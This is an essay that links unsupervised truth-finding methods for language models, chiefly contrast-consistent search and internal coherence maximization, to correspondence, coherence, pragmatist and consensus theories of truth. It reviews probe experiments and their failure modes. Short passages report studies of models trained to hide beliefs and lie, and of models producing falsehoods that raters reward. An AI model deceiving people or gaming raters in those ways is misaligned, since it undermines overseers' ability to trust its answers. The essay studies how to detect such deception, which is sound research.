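# Theories of truth assumed by unsupervised truth-finding methods for language models

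## Four theories of truth and the problem of missing labels

Unsupervised truth-finding methods aim to get true answers from a language model when nobody can supply the correct answers. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it. Engineers usually train one to answer well by showing it correct answers or by having people rate its answers. The answer recorded as correct for a question is called a ground-truth label, and it can be used to train or score a model. An unsupervised method uses questions but no ground-truth labels.

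Labels may be missing because correct answers and outside checkers are often costly or impractical to obtain, as *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) points out. The harder case, which Wen and colleagues take as their starting point in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), is tasks too difficult for people to demonstrate or evaluate reliably. A supervisor who cannot tell a sound proof from a plausible but faulty one can still label proofs, but the model will learn the supervisor's errors. According to *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), models that learn from human labels may imitate the mistakes a human would make, or produce false claims that human raters would score highly.

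In such cases the model may still contain the information needed for a right answer, because its training text includes the work of specialists in fields its supervisors never studied. The difficulty is extracting that information and distinguishing it from everything else the model has absorbed. A method must measure or maximize some quantity in place of correctness, and that quantity is its proxy for truth. Proxies that researchers have tried include consistency among statements, agreement among repeated answers, and how well answers hold up in argument.

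These proxies resemble positions in a much older philosophical dispute. Some philosophers have held that truth is coherence among beliefs, others that it is what inquirers would agree on. Their opponents have spent over a century looking for falsehoods that would meet the proposed condition. This work is of practical use here mainly because a falsehood that challenges a theory of truth is a good candidate for one that the matching method would mistake for a truth.

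### What a language model offers to measure

Training begins with pretraining. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which number in the billions, until the model predicts well which word (strictly, which fragment of a word) comes next in a huge body of text. Given the words so far, the pretrained model returns a probability for every possible next word. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

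P(answer | question) = P(word 1 | question) × P(word 2 | question, word 1) × …

This procedure does not mark which sentences are true. The model is trained to predict pages that repeat a common misconception in the same way as pages that correct it. It may therefore give a wrong answer even when it has the information needed for the right one, because the wrong answer usually follows that question in written text.

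To get an answer by sampling, a program draws the next word at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because each draw is random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Asked for the capital of Australia, a weak model might answer Canberra in sixty runs out of a hundred and Sydney in thirty. Anyone can count these answers without knowing which is right.

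Researchers can also take measurements inside the model before it answers. The model passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. These can contain information that the answer does not show. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a single property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in French or whether it is true.

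After pretraining, engineers train the model further through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller collection of examples, typically questions with good answers attached. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a number (the reward), and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-reward answers more probable. Labels ordinarily provide the answers in the fine-tuning examples, the standard behind the reward, and the targets for a probe.

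Without labels, each procedure still needs a training target. Wen and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained model on labels it generated itself. Other methods, reviewed in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, treat the majority answer among many samples as correct, or reward the model for its own confidence. The training algorithm increases whatever reward it is given, so it will not favour true answers over false ones that earn the same reward.

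### Correspondence, coherence, pragmatism and consensus

Theories of truth are attempts to identify what all true statements have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Truth* (2006) traces the modern debate to the early twentieth century, when the correspondence, coherence and pragmatist theories were rivals. The form of the consensus theory relevant here came later.

The correspondence theory is the view that a statement is true if it matches how things are. Bertrand Russell defended it in *Truth and Falsehood* (1912), a chapter of an introduction to philosophy. For example, the belief that Charles I died on the scaffold is true because he was executed there in 1649, and the belief that he died in his bed is false, however vivid it is and however carefully it was formed. Russell also tried to explain what this matching consists of. When Othello believes that Desdemona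 loves Cassio, his mind stands in a relation to Desdemona, loving and Cassio, in that order. The belief would be true if those three things, in the same order, formed a unit in the world, namely Desdemona's love for Cassio, but it is false because she does not love him.

On Russell's account, examining a belief by itself therefore cannot reveal whether it is true. This matters for unsupervised methods because they examine little besides the model's statements and activations.

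According to the coherence theory, a statement is true if it belongs to a suitable set of mutually supporting beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* gives the example of a drunk driver who says that pink elephants are dancing on the road ahead. His passengers do not need to inspect the road very closely, because the claim conflicts with much else that they believe: elephants are grey, none live nearby, there is no zoo or circus in the area, drunk people sometimes hallucinate, and nobody else sees any elephants. A coherence theorist holds that the claim's falsehood consists in this failure to fit with their other beliefs.

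A coherence theory has to specify a set of beliefs and the relation a statement must have to that set to be true. Consistency alone is too weak, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Coherence Theory of Truth* explains. Suppose that nothing I believe settles the colour of my neighbour's new car. "The car is entirely red" and "the car is entirely blue" are then both consistent with my beliefs, so both would be true if consistency were enough. Stronger versions require that the other members of the set entail the statement, or that the members explain and support one another. Versions also differ in whether the set contains the beliefs that actual people now hold, the beliefs that people like us would hold at the limit of inquiry, or the beliefs of an all-knowing being.

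Textbooks usually cite Harold Joachim, a British idealist writing in 1906, as the defender of the coherence theory. He placed truth in the "systematic coherence" of a whole and thought that any single judgment could be true only to a degree, which differs considerably from the modern formula. *The Myth of the Coherence Theory of Truth* argues that none of the philosophers usually called coherence theorists held the view. That seems too strong if it includes recent writers, since James Young has defended a coherence theory since the 1990s. Still, it is a fair warning against treating the modern formula as the settled doctrine of a school.

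Some pragmatist theories define truth as what proves itself in use, and others as what would withstand continued inquiry. Charles Sanders Peirce took the second view in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), where he called the truth the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example was the speed of light. Investigators who measure it using the transits of Venus, the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, or an apparatus on the ground may get different results at first, but their results move toward the same figure as each improves the method. Peirce allowed that human perversity might get an arbitrary proposition universally accepted for as long as the human race lasts, but he held that this would not change the truth, because investigation carried far enough would still reach a different conclusion.

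William James tied truth to usefulness. In *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth* (1907), he imagined being lost and starving in the woods and finding what looks like a cow-path. On his account, the thought that there is a house at the end of it is true because acting on it leads to the house. He called the true "the expedient in the way of our thinking", meaning expedient in the long run and on the whole. He also admitted that people check very few of their beliefs this way. We take the thing on the wall for a clock and time a lecture by it without having seen its mechanism. He held that we rely on most truths without checking them, but that somebody must be able to verify them directly.

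The difference between Peirce and James matters because a belief can work well for years and still fail under further questioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) notes that James counted beliefs as satisfactory well before they could withstand all further inquiry, and that he never said how long the long run should be. A method that rewards an answer for having worked so far is closer to James, while one that rewards an answer for surviving attack is closer to Peirce, provided the attack is good enough to stand in for the inquiries nobody has yet made.

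The consensus theory holds that truth is what inquirers agree on, or would agree on under good conditions. It overlaps with Peirce's view, since his formula also includes agreement. But Peirce treats agreement as the end point of investigating a common world, whereas consensus theorists make the agreement itself the condition of truth.

Versions of this theory differ in the kind of agreement they require. The crudest requires only actual agreement, so that the majority's belief is true because the majority holds it. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who gave the theory its best-known form in the early 1970s, required the agreement that a rational discussion would produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas* quotes his condition for a statement's truth as the "potential assent of all others". He later listed the most important conditions of such a discussion: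 it excludes no one who could make a relevant contribution, all participants have an equal voice, they give their honest opinion without deceiving others or themselves, and the procedure is free of coercion.

Suppose a family agrees that a grandmother was born in 1931 because the eldest uncle said so, the others did not want to contradict him, and nobody called the cousin who has the birth certificate. This is actual agreement, but it does not meet Habermas's conditions. Unlike the result of a show of hands, meeting those conditions can never be confirmed, because one can find out that a discussion excluded somebody but cannot establish that it was fully open and free. Habermas, the main defender of the consensus theory of truth, later gave it up. He concluded that the objective world makes statements true, and kept ideal consensus as his account of moral rightness.

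All four views assume that truth has a nature for a theory to capture, which deflationists deny. Gottlob Frege remarked that "It is true that I smell the scent of violets" has the same content as "I smell the scent of violets". Deflationists think the word "true" is useful only where we cannot repeat the statement itself, as in "what he will say tomorrow is true". A deflationist would find it odd to ask which theory of truth a training method embodies. But the practical problem would remain, since a deflationist also wants the model to answer that Charles I died on the scaffold if and only if he did.

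### The nature of truth and its criterion

Philosophers distinguish the nature of truth, which is what truth consists in, from a criterion of truth, which is a sign by which we recognize it. Similarly, a chemist can recognize an acid because it turns litmus paper red, but reddening paper isn't what makes it an acid. Russell thought that asking what we mean by calling a belief true differs from asking which beliefs are true, and that anyone who confused the two questions would answer neither. He rejected coherence as the meaning of truth, partly because more than one system of beliefs might be coherent, but he called it "a most important test of truth" once a certain amount of truth is known. This condition is a problem for unsupervised methods, which start without any answers that someone has certified as true.

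Not everyone has accepted the division between the test of truth and its nature. In 1939 the American philosopher Brand Blanshard argued that because coherence is the test of truth, truth cannot consist in matching objective facts. If it did, coherence could not be the test, because nothing guarantees that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs matches the facts. Nicholas Rescher replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on coherence, that the argument works only if coherence is an infallible test. If coherence is merely a good test, we should expect it to give the wrong answer now and then. The reply looks decisive against that argument, but it may miss part of what Blanshard was doing. Stern (2004), in *Coherence as a Test for Truth*, reads both Blanshard and the earlier idealist F. H. Bradley as proposing coherence as a criterion for use in inquiry, one that people cannot do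 without because perception and memory are fallible.

James resisted the division for a different reason. His critics said that verification is only a sign of truth, a clumsy way of finding out which ideas were already true. He answered that just as no hidden quality of wealth explains why rich people have money, no hidden quality of truth explains why an idea can be verified.

The usual division between what truth is and what indicates it suits engineers. They can build a method on a fallible sign of truth, such as agreement, without believing that truth is agreement, just as a chemist can use litmus without accepting a particular theory of acids.

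### When a method assumes a theory

It is still possible to say something exact about a method while leaving its designers' opinions aside. Every method has an objective, a rule that turns a set of answers into a score. Say that a method assumes a theory of truth if its objective gives a perfect score to any answers that meet the theory's condition, whatever the facts. In symbols, let *a* be a set of answers, *S*(*a*) its score, *S*max the highest possible score, and *C* the theory's condition. The method assumes the theory if

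*C*(*a*) implies *S*(*a*) = *S*max,

and the implication holds however the world happens to be.

This definition is useful only for objectives that give some answers less than a perfect score, since a rule that gave every answer a perfect score would meet it for all theories at once. Correspondence is a special case because its condition mentions the facts. An objective that assumes it must give perfect scores to different answers when the facts are different. The score therefore has to depend on the facts, usually through ground-truth labels. If a label is wrong, a wrong answer gets a perfect score.

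Three questions bring out what a given objective rewards:

1. What earns a perfect score?
2. Could false answers earn it?
3. What must hold for the score to track the facts?

A toy objective might give a perfect score whenever a model labels one of the statements "Charles I died on the scaffold" and "Charles I did not die on the scaffold" as true and the other as false. The incorrect pair of labels then scores as well as the correct one. The score can track the facts only if something outside the objective favors the correct pair, perhaps the way the model represents true and false statements internally. Whether anything does so is an empirical question. One known problem is that a dataset may contain a salient feature, a property that the model represents strongly and that a label-free method may find instead of truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised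 Elicitation* adds the possibility that people looking at the same data cannot detect this feature.

The third question usually takes the most work to answer, because the answer depends on the model and the data as well as the objective. The first can often be answered from the objective alone, and the pairings in the table below are based only on that. They are provisional and still need to be checked against how each method works and the experiments on it.

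| Method | What earns a high score | Theory it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a probe trained without labels | Opposite probabilities for opposite answers | Coherence, in the weak form of consistency |
| Internal coherence maximization (ICM), a search for labels | Labels that the model finds mutually predictable and logically consistent | Coherence, as mutual support |
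| Self-consistency voting | Being the most frequent answer among many samples | Consensus, as actual agreement |
| Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) | Matching the model's own majority answer | Consensus, as actual agreement |
| Debate | Convincing a judge in the face of an opponent's objections | Pragmatist, in Peirce's version, with something of Habermas |
| Training confidence against known answers | Stated probabilities that fit the recorded answers | Correspondence |
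| Estimating confidence without known answers | Stated probabilities that fit a substitute, such as agreement among samples | Correspondence in aim, consensus in what it measures |

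## Probes that look for consistency under negation

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without labels by requiring it to give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to one. This requirement relies on the logical fact that exactly one of a clear-cut statement and its negation is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced CCS for cases where a model's output repeats a misconception but its activations distinguish that misconception from the truth.

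### How CCS trains a probe

The procedure starts from a list of yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". For each question, a program writes two texts, called a contrast pair, one ending with the answer Yes and the other with No. One answer is right and the other wrong, but the procedure needs no label for which is right. The model processes both texts, and the program records the activations at the end of each.

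These activations differ in an obvious and useless way, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Burns and colleagues try to remove the difference by normalization. They average the activations of all the Yes texts and subtract that average from each of them, and then do the same for the No texts. (They also rescale the results, which matters less.)

The probe itself is linear. It multiplies each normalized activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. Call this number *p*+ for the Yes text and *p*− for the No text. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

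loss = (*p*+ − (1 − *p*−))² + min(*p*+, *p*−)²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when *p*+ and *p*− add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The confidence term, on the right, is zero when at least one of the two numbers is zero. Without it, a probe that always returned 0.5 would have a perfect score. After training, the answer to a new question is Yes if the average of *p*+ and 1 − *p*− is above 0.5.

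Without normalization, a probe could reach almost zero loss by detecting the last word, with *p*+ near 1 and *p*− near 0 on every question. Subtracting each group's average prevents this for a linear probe. The normalized activations average zero for both the Yes texts and the No texts, so before the squeezing step the probe's output averages *b* on both groups. It therefore cannot be high on all the Yes texts and low on all the No texts. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that on simple factual statements, the constant difference between the two endings was 1.7 times as large as the variation from one statement to the next in the median model.

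### Which probes score perfectly

The correct answer to "Are cats mammals?" is Yes, and the correct answer to "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" is No. If the texts also mention a character named Alice, who thinks the answer to both is No, four probes would score as follows.

| What the probe tracks | Cats: *p*+, *p*− | Sum: *p*+, *p*− | Average loss | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
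| The exact inverse of the truth | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| Nothing (always 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | No answer |
| Whether Alice agrees | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 of 2 |

For the third probe, the consistency term is (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 and the confidence term is 0.5² = 0.25. The other three probes have a loss of zero on both questions. A real probe's loss only comes close to zero, since the squeezing function never returns exactly 0 or 1. In the sense defined earlier, CCS therefore assumes the weakest form of a coherence theory, which requires only consistency between a statement and its negation.

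The loss also pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 or 1. A probe that returns 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, and it can cut this to 0.0001 by returning 0.99 and 0.01. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, conclude that the outputs can at best indicate which statements a model accepts, not how confident it is in them.

A probe that tracks truth and one that tracks its inverse score equally, so someone has to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and reported the more accurate one, so the reported accuracy of CCS could not fall below 50%. They describe a way to choose between the readings without labels, using conjunctions of statements, but later users have generally relied on labels. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting answers that a model has made up, includes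 CCS and uses labelled training data to choose the reading.

Choosing between a probe's two readings takes very little information, but it can make the probe look better than it is. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) cites Fabien Roger's finding that some probes with random weights separate true from false statements well once someone chooses the better reading.

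### The original results and what produced them

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive and answering questions about a passage. They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, in which the model is given the question without worked examples and the answer to which it assigns the higher probability is taken. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for zero-shot prompting, or 67.2% after a correction for the models' tendency to favour one of the two answers. These averages exclude one model whose training had included nine of the ten datasets. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

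CCS made a modest gain of four points, and its accuracy varied about half as much when the wording of the prompt changed.

The test closest to the method's purpose used misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues placed wrongly answered questions before the real one to try to make the model answer wrongly too. This made little difference to most of the models. In UnifiedQA, it cut zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe seems to have detected something the output does not show. But examples with correct answers affected the models in much the same way as examples with wrong ones, so the prefix may have hurt accuracy simply because it was unfamiliar. The result also held only for activations from UnifiedQA's encoder. With activations from the decoder, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

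The consistency requirement may also contribute little to CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues took the difference between the two normalized sets of activations in each pair and applied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most. PCA scored 70.1%, about one point below CCS. Scott Emmons concluded that most of the accuracy came from the contrast pairs together with ordinary unsupervised learning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues largely agree with him in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), because they found that CCS and PCA give the same answers more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

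A short calculation by Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, helps to explain the agreement. Let *X* and *Y* be the positions of the Yes text and the No text along some direction. Normalization makes both average zero, so the variance that PCA maximizes is

Var(*X* − *Y*) = E(*X*²) + E(*Y*²) − 2E(*XY*).

The first two terms correspond to confidence and are large when the texts lie far from zero. The last corresponds to consistency and is large when the two texts in a pair lie on opposite sides of zero. PCA therefore tends to find much the same directions as CCS without using logic. Both methods find a direction along which the two texts in each pair differ strongly, and that direction tracks truth only if truth is the largest difference left after normalization.

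The method also depends on labels in a less visible way. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct equally often, which requires knowing the answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that the method suffers when the training questions are unbalanced. Normalization is a likely reason. Suppose some activation is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Its variance among the Yes texts is 1 if Yes is right half the time, but falls to 0.36 if Yes is right nine times in ten, and other differences may then stand out more.

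### Arbitrary features and inserted opinions

Alice's opinion is only one of the features that can achieve a loss of zero. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any rule *h* that assigns 0 or 1 to each question has a matching probe with zero loss. The proof sets *p*+ = *h* and *p*− = 1 − *h*. The consistency term is then (*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))² = 0, and the confidence term is min(*h*, 1 − *h*)², which is also 0 because *h* is either 0 or 1. The rule could be the true answers or whether the question has an even number of letters. For 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ such rules, all with the same loss.

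Their second theorem covers the imperfect probes that training produces in practice. Any probe's answers can be reversed on any chosen set of questions by replacing *p*+ with 1 − *p*+ and *p*− with 1 − *p*− on those questions. The consistency term stays the same, since only the sign inside the square changes. So for any probe and any choice of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss as the original. The proof needs a small correction to the confidence term, which originally accounts for outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. The corrected version takes the smallest of *p*+, *p*−, 1 − *p*+ and 1 − *p*−.

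Both theorems assume that a probe can be any function of the questions. A real probe is a linear function of the activations, and training has to find it. For example, the activations may not encode the number of letters in a question in a form that a linear probe could use. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their proofs remove the theoretical reason for expecting CCS to find truth, but what it finds depends on the model, the prompts and the training procedure.

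"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested what contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds by adding features to the prompts. The paper mainly used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained each kind of probe 50 times from different random starting points. One experiment added "Banana" to the end of a random half of a set of film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised probes had classified ordinary reviews well, but with the extra words their accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance. A substantial number of the CCS probes instead separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts with 100% accuracy.

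This is surprising because both texts in a pair end with the same word, which should cancel out. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the model also represents combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana". Normalization subtracts one average from all the texts that say "positive", whichever word follows. The remainder can then have opposite signs for the two texts in each pair, with the signs reversed between the Banana pairs and the Shed pairs. A probe that reads this remainder is consistent and confident, but its output has nothing to do with the review.

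In the next, more realistic experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion of each one, chosen at random. The CCS probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but predicted the sentiment of the reviews themselves poorly. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla, while a model further trained to follow instructions needed several repetitions. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may not track opinions, and may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt repeats the one in Alice's statement.

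A third experiment avoids that doubt because Alice gives no opinion on the question at hand. The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the worked examples, Alice answers correctly unless the topic is a company. She dislikes capitalism, so she refuses to say "company" and gives a wrong topic instead. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies while doing well on other topics. PCA mostly gave the right topic. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result in three other models. They also found that Alice's stated opinions misled probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

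### Negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS probes can pick up a distractor even when nobody has added one to the data. They trained probes on the activations of Meta's LLaMA 30B, using contrast pairs made from plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The losses were low, but the probes were right only 50% to 57% of the time. They had mostly learned to detect negation. In two of the three layers for which Levinstein and Herrmann give figures, the average output was at least 0.97 for affirmative sentences and at most 0.04 for negated ones.

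Normalization should have prevented this but did not, perhaps partly because of the choice of probe. These figures come from a probe with an extra layer of 100 units, which can use differences that remain after normalization removes the averages. But Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes across the variety of set-ups they tried.

Training a probe with labels does not solve the problem with negation either. In the same study, a probe trained on labelled affirmative statements about other subjects, using the model's last layer, classified scientific facts with 83% accuracy. On negated versions of those facts, it was 41% accurate, which is worse than guessing. Adding the affirmative facts and labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53%. A probe that fails on negated statements has probably learned something narrower than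 truth, perhaps "true and contains no negation".

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that adding more coherence conditions would not be enough. A probe might track whether a sentence is both true and commonly believed. The negation of "*x* is true and commonly believed" is "*x* is false or not commonly believed", and their probabilities add up to 1, so this probe passes the CCS test just as a probe for truth does. Requiring the probe to obey all the axioms of probability would rule out some rival properties but leave many others.

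### Russell's objection to coherence

Bertrand Russell raised a similar difficulty for the coherence theory in 1907. William Stubbs, a historian and bishop, had died of natural causes a few years earlier. Russell pointed out that "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" also fits into a consistent set of propositions if one adjusts the others, for example by supposing that the newspapers agreed not to report the trial. If fitting into some consistent set were enough for truth, it would be true that the bishop was hanged.

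The theorems of Farquhar and colleagues show that Russell's objection to coherence theories of truth also applies to CCS. For the question of whether Bishop Stubbs was hanged, a probe that gives Yes a probability of 1 and No a probability of 0 has the same loss as a probe that does the reverse. CCS is more exposed to the objection than coherence theories are, because they require a false story about the bishop to be coherent as a whole, while CCS compares each statement only with its own negation. A probe could accept both that the bishop was hanged and that he died in bed and still have zero loss, as long as it rejected the negation of each.

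The parallel breaks down because Russell could use any set of propositions that a person might invent, while a probe can use only what the model's activations contain. They may contain nothing that corresponds to a world in which the bishop was hanged. Coherence theorists answer Russell in a similar way, by admitting only sets of beliefs that someone actually holds. Another difference is that Russell was attacking an account of the nature of truth, which one possible counterexample is enough to refute, while Burns and colleagues needed only a criterion that false answers rarely meet.

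The objection therefore does not settle whether CCS works, which depends on how many features with this structure a model represents strongly and whether truth is the most salient of them.

### Whether truth stands out

Burns and colleagues believed that few other features would have the right structure, and some of their results support this. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. A feature peculiar to product reviews would probably not help with unrelated tasks. Burns has also suggested that if only a few such features exist, people could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge.

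Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few features would be consistent under negation. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent under negation as the truth. This seems a strong reason to think that rival features exist, but it doesn't show that they stand out more than truth does on ordinary questions, where the prompt doesn't include anyone's opinion.

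Laurito and colleagues accepted that distractors exist and tried to remove them before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalization, averages the activations of the two texts in each pair. Whatever distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one should largely cancel in this average, while anything the two texts share, such as the word "Banana", remains. The method then groups pairs with similar averages and normalizes the activations within each group instead of over the whole dataset. The table gives the accuracy on film reviews for the language model Mistral-7B.

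| Probe | With inserted words | With Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with cluster normalization | 77% | 77% |
| PCA | 51% | 68% |
| PCA with cluster normalization | 81% | 69% |
| Trained with labels | 94% | 85% |

Cluster normalization greatly improves CCS in both cases, but it barely helps PCA when the distractor is Alice's opinion. Cluster normalization does not help when the prompt changes whose answers the model is producing. On a set of claims that included common misconceptions, telling the model that a careful professor was answering raised the accuracy of CCS from 66% to 76% without cluster normalization and from 65% to 76% with it. Laurito and colleagues say their method cannot separate what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing.

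Mallen and colleagues built a test for that distinction. They fine-tuned "quirky" models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name is Bob. In Bob's arithmetic, a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78. Since each model has learned both ways of answering, they can check whether a probe still finds the correct answer when the model is giving Bob's. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones.

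Each probe's score is the fraction it closed of the gap between a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers (0) and a probe trained on correct labels where Alice is answering (1). CCS scored 0.54 on average, the same as the PCA method, while a probe trained with labels on the same contrast pairs scored 0.75. CCS had the advantage that it rarely switched to Bob's answers when Bob's name appeared. Most of its errors arose because it was a mediocre probe to begin with.

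When Mallen and colleagues instead trained the unsupervised probes on all the questions for both characters, CCS's score fell to 0.15 and PCA's to 0.36. They conclude that these methods do not benefit directly from being unsupervised. CCS was also sensitive to format. On Mistral-7B, its score dropped from 0.67 to about zero when the wording of the questions varied, while the labelled probe on contrast pairs dropped only from 0.87 to 0.83.

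### CCS and truth directions since 2025

Researchers now use CCS mostly as a baseline, as in *OpenHalDet* and the stress tests of *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Gorbett and colleagues, who studied 15 models with up to 405 billion parameters, rely on probes trained with labels for their main results and discuss CCS in an appendix. In the original method, Burns and colleagues trained the probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Gorbett and colleagues found that this can select the wrong run, because a probe that carries no information about the claims can reach a lower loss than one that tracks the truth.

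More recent work also suggests there may be no single direction for CCS to find. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that the directions separating a model's correct answers from its mistakes depend on the task and fail to transfer between tasks. This conflicts with the successful transfer between datasets that Burns and colleagues found, although they tested which of two supplied answers was true, whereas the 2025 paper tested whether the model's own answer was right.

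*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) is the most direct test of the hope behind CCS, although it evaluates other lie detectors. On 31 models whose prompts led them to lie, probes on activations did better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite, and confirmed the beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Every activation-based detector lost much of its accuracy on these 13 models. A judge that read the written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected for beliefs that show up in that reasoning. Probes may therefore work worst when a model's output is least trustworthy, which is when Burns and colleagues most wanted to use them.

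Gorbett and colleagues also found a drawback of training for consistency. They gave pairs of models opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both contradicts itself, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. If a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, the error can't be detected this way. When two models' text answers both endorsed a false claim, both had also rejected the true one in at most 5% of cases. For probes trained with labels on both claims of each pair, the figure was between 23% and 73% on three of the four datasets. Part of the gap came from the models' tendency to answer Yes to everything, but training on both claims had also made the probes' errors more consistent. Without further assumptions, unlabelled verdicts are not enough to estimate how often models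 share such errors, because swapping which claim in a pair is true would turn a shared correct answer into a shared error without changing any recorded verdict.

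## Labels chosen because they fit together

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) labels a collection of claims as true or false, choosing the labels so that a pretrained model can predict each one from all the others. It is stricter than CCS because each label must fit with hundreds of others, not only with the label of the opposite claim. Wen and colleagues introduced the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* and designed it partly to avoid the features that CCS had detected instead of truth.

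### How ICM scores a set of labels

The method needs a pretrained model with no further training and a list of unlabelled claims. A typical item contains a maths problem, a proposed solution and the words "I think this Claim is", after which the model gives probabilities for "True" and "False". To see how well one label fits, a program puts the other claims and their current labels into the prompt as worked examples and reads off the probability of the label in question. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

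P(D) = Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

Here D is the labelled collection, *x*ᵢ is a claim and *y*ᵢ is its label. P(D) is zero if the model assigns every label a probability of 1 given the rest of the collection, and negative otherwise.

The second part of the score counts contradictions. The researchers supply a simple rule for each task, for example that two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be true, or that "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". I(D) is the number of violations, and the full score is

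U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30.

The table below uses four claims: 15 + 27 = 42, 15 + 27 = 32, 8 × 7 = 56 and 8 × 7 = 54. The probabilities in the second column are invented, and the other figures follow from the formulas. I(D) counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

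| Labels, in the order above | Probability of each label given the other three | P(D) | I(D) | U(D), α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.5 | −2.77 | 0 | −139 |
| False, True, False, True | 0.7 | −1.43 | 0 | −71 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The labels in the top row are all correct. Any three of them make the pattern clear, so the model confidently predicts the fourth. In the next row, the labels are correct for the addition and wrong for the multiplication. They don't contradict each other, but no single idea connects them, so the model can only guess.

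Reversing every label, as in the third row, restores a pattern. The model should still predict these labels less confidently than the true ones, because it learned in pretraining what "True" and "False" usually mean. This gives ICM, unlike CCS, a basis for ranking the true labels above their exact inverse. When Wen and colleagues started the search from labels that were all wrong, accuracy on one benchmark fell only moderately.

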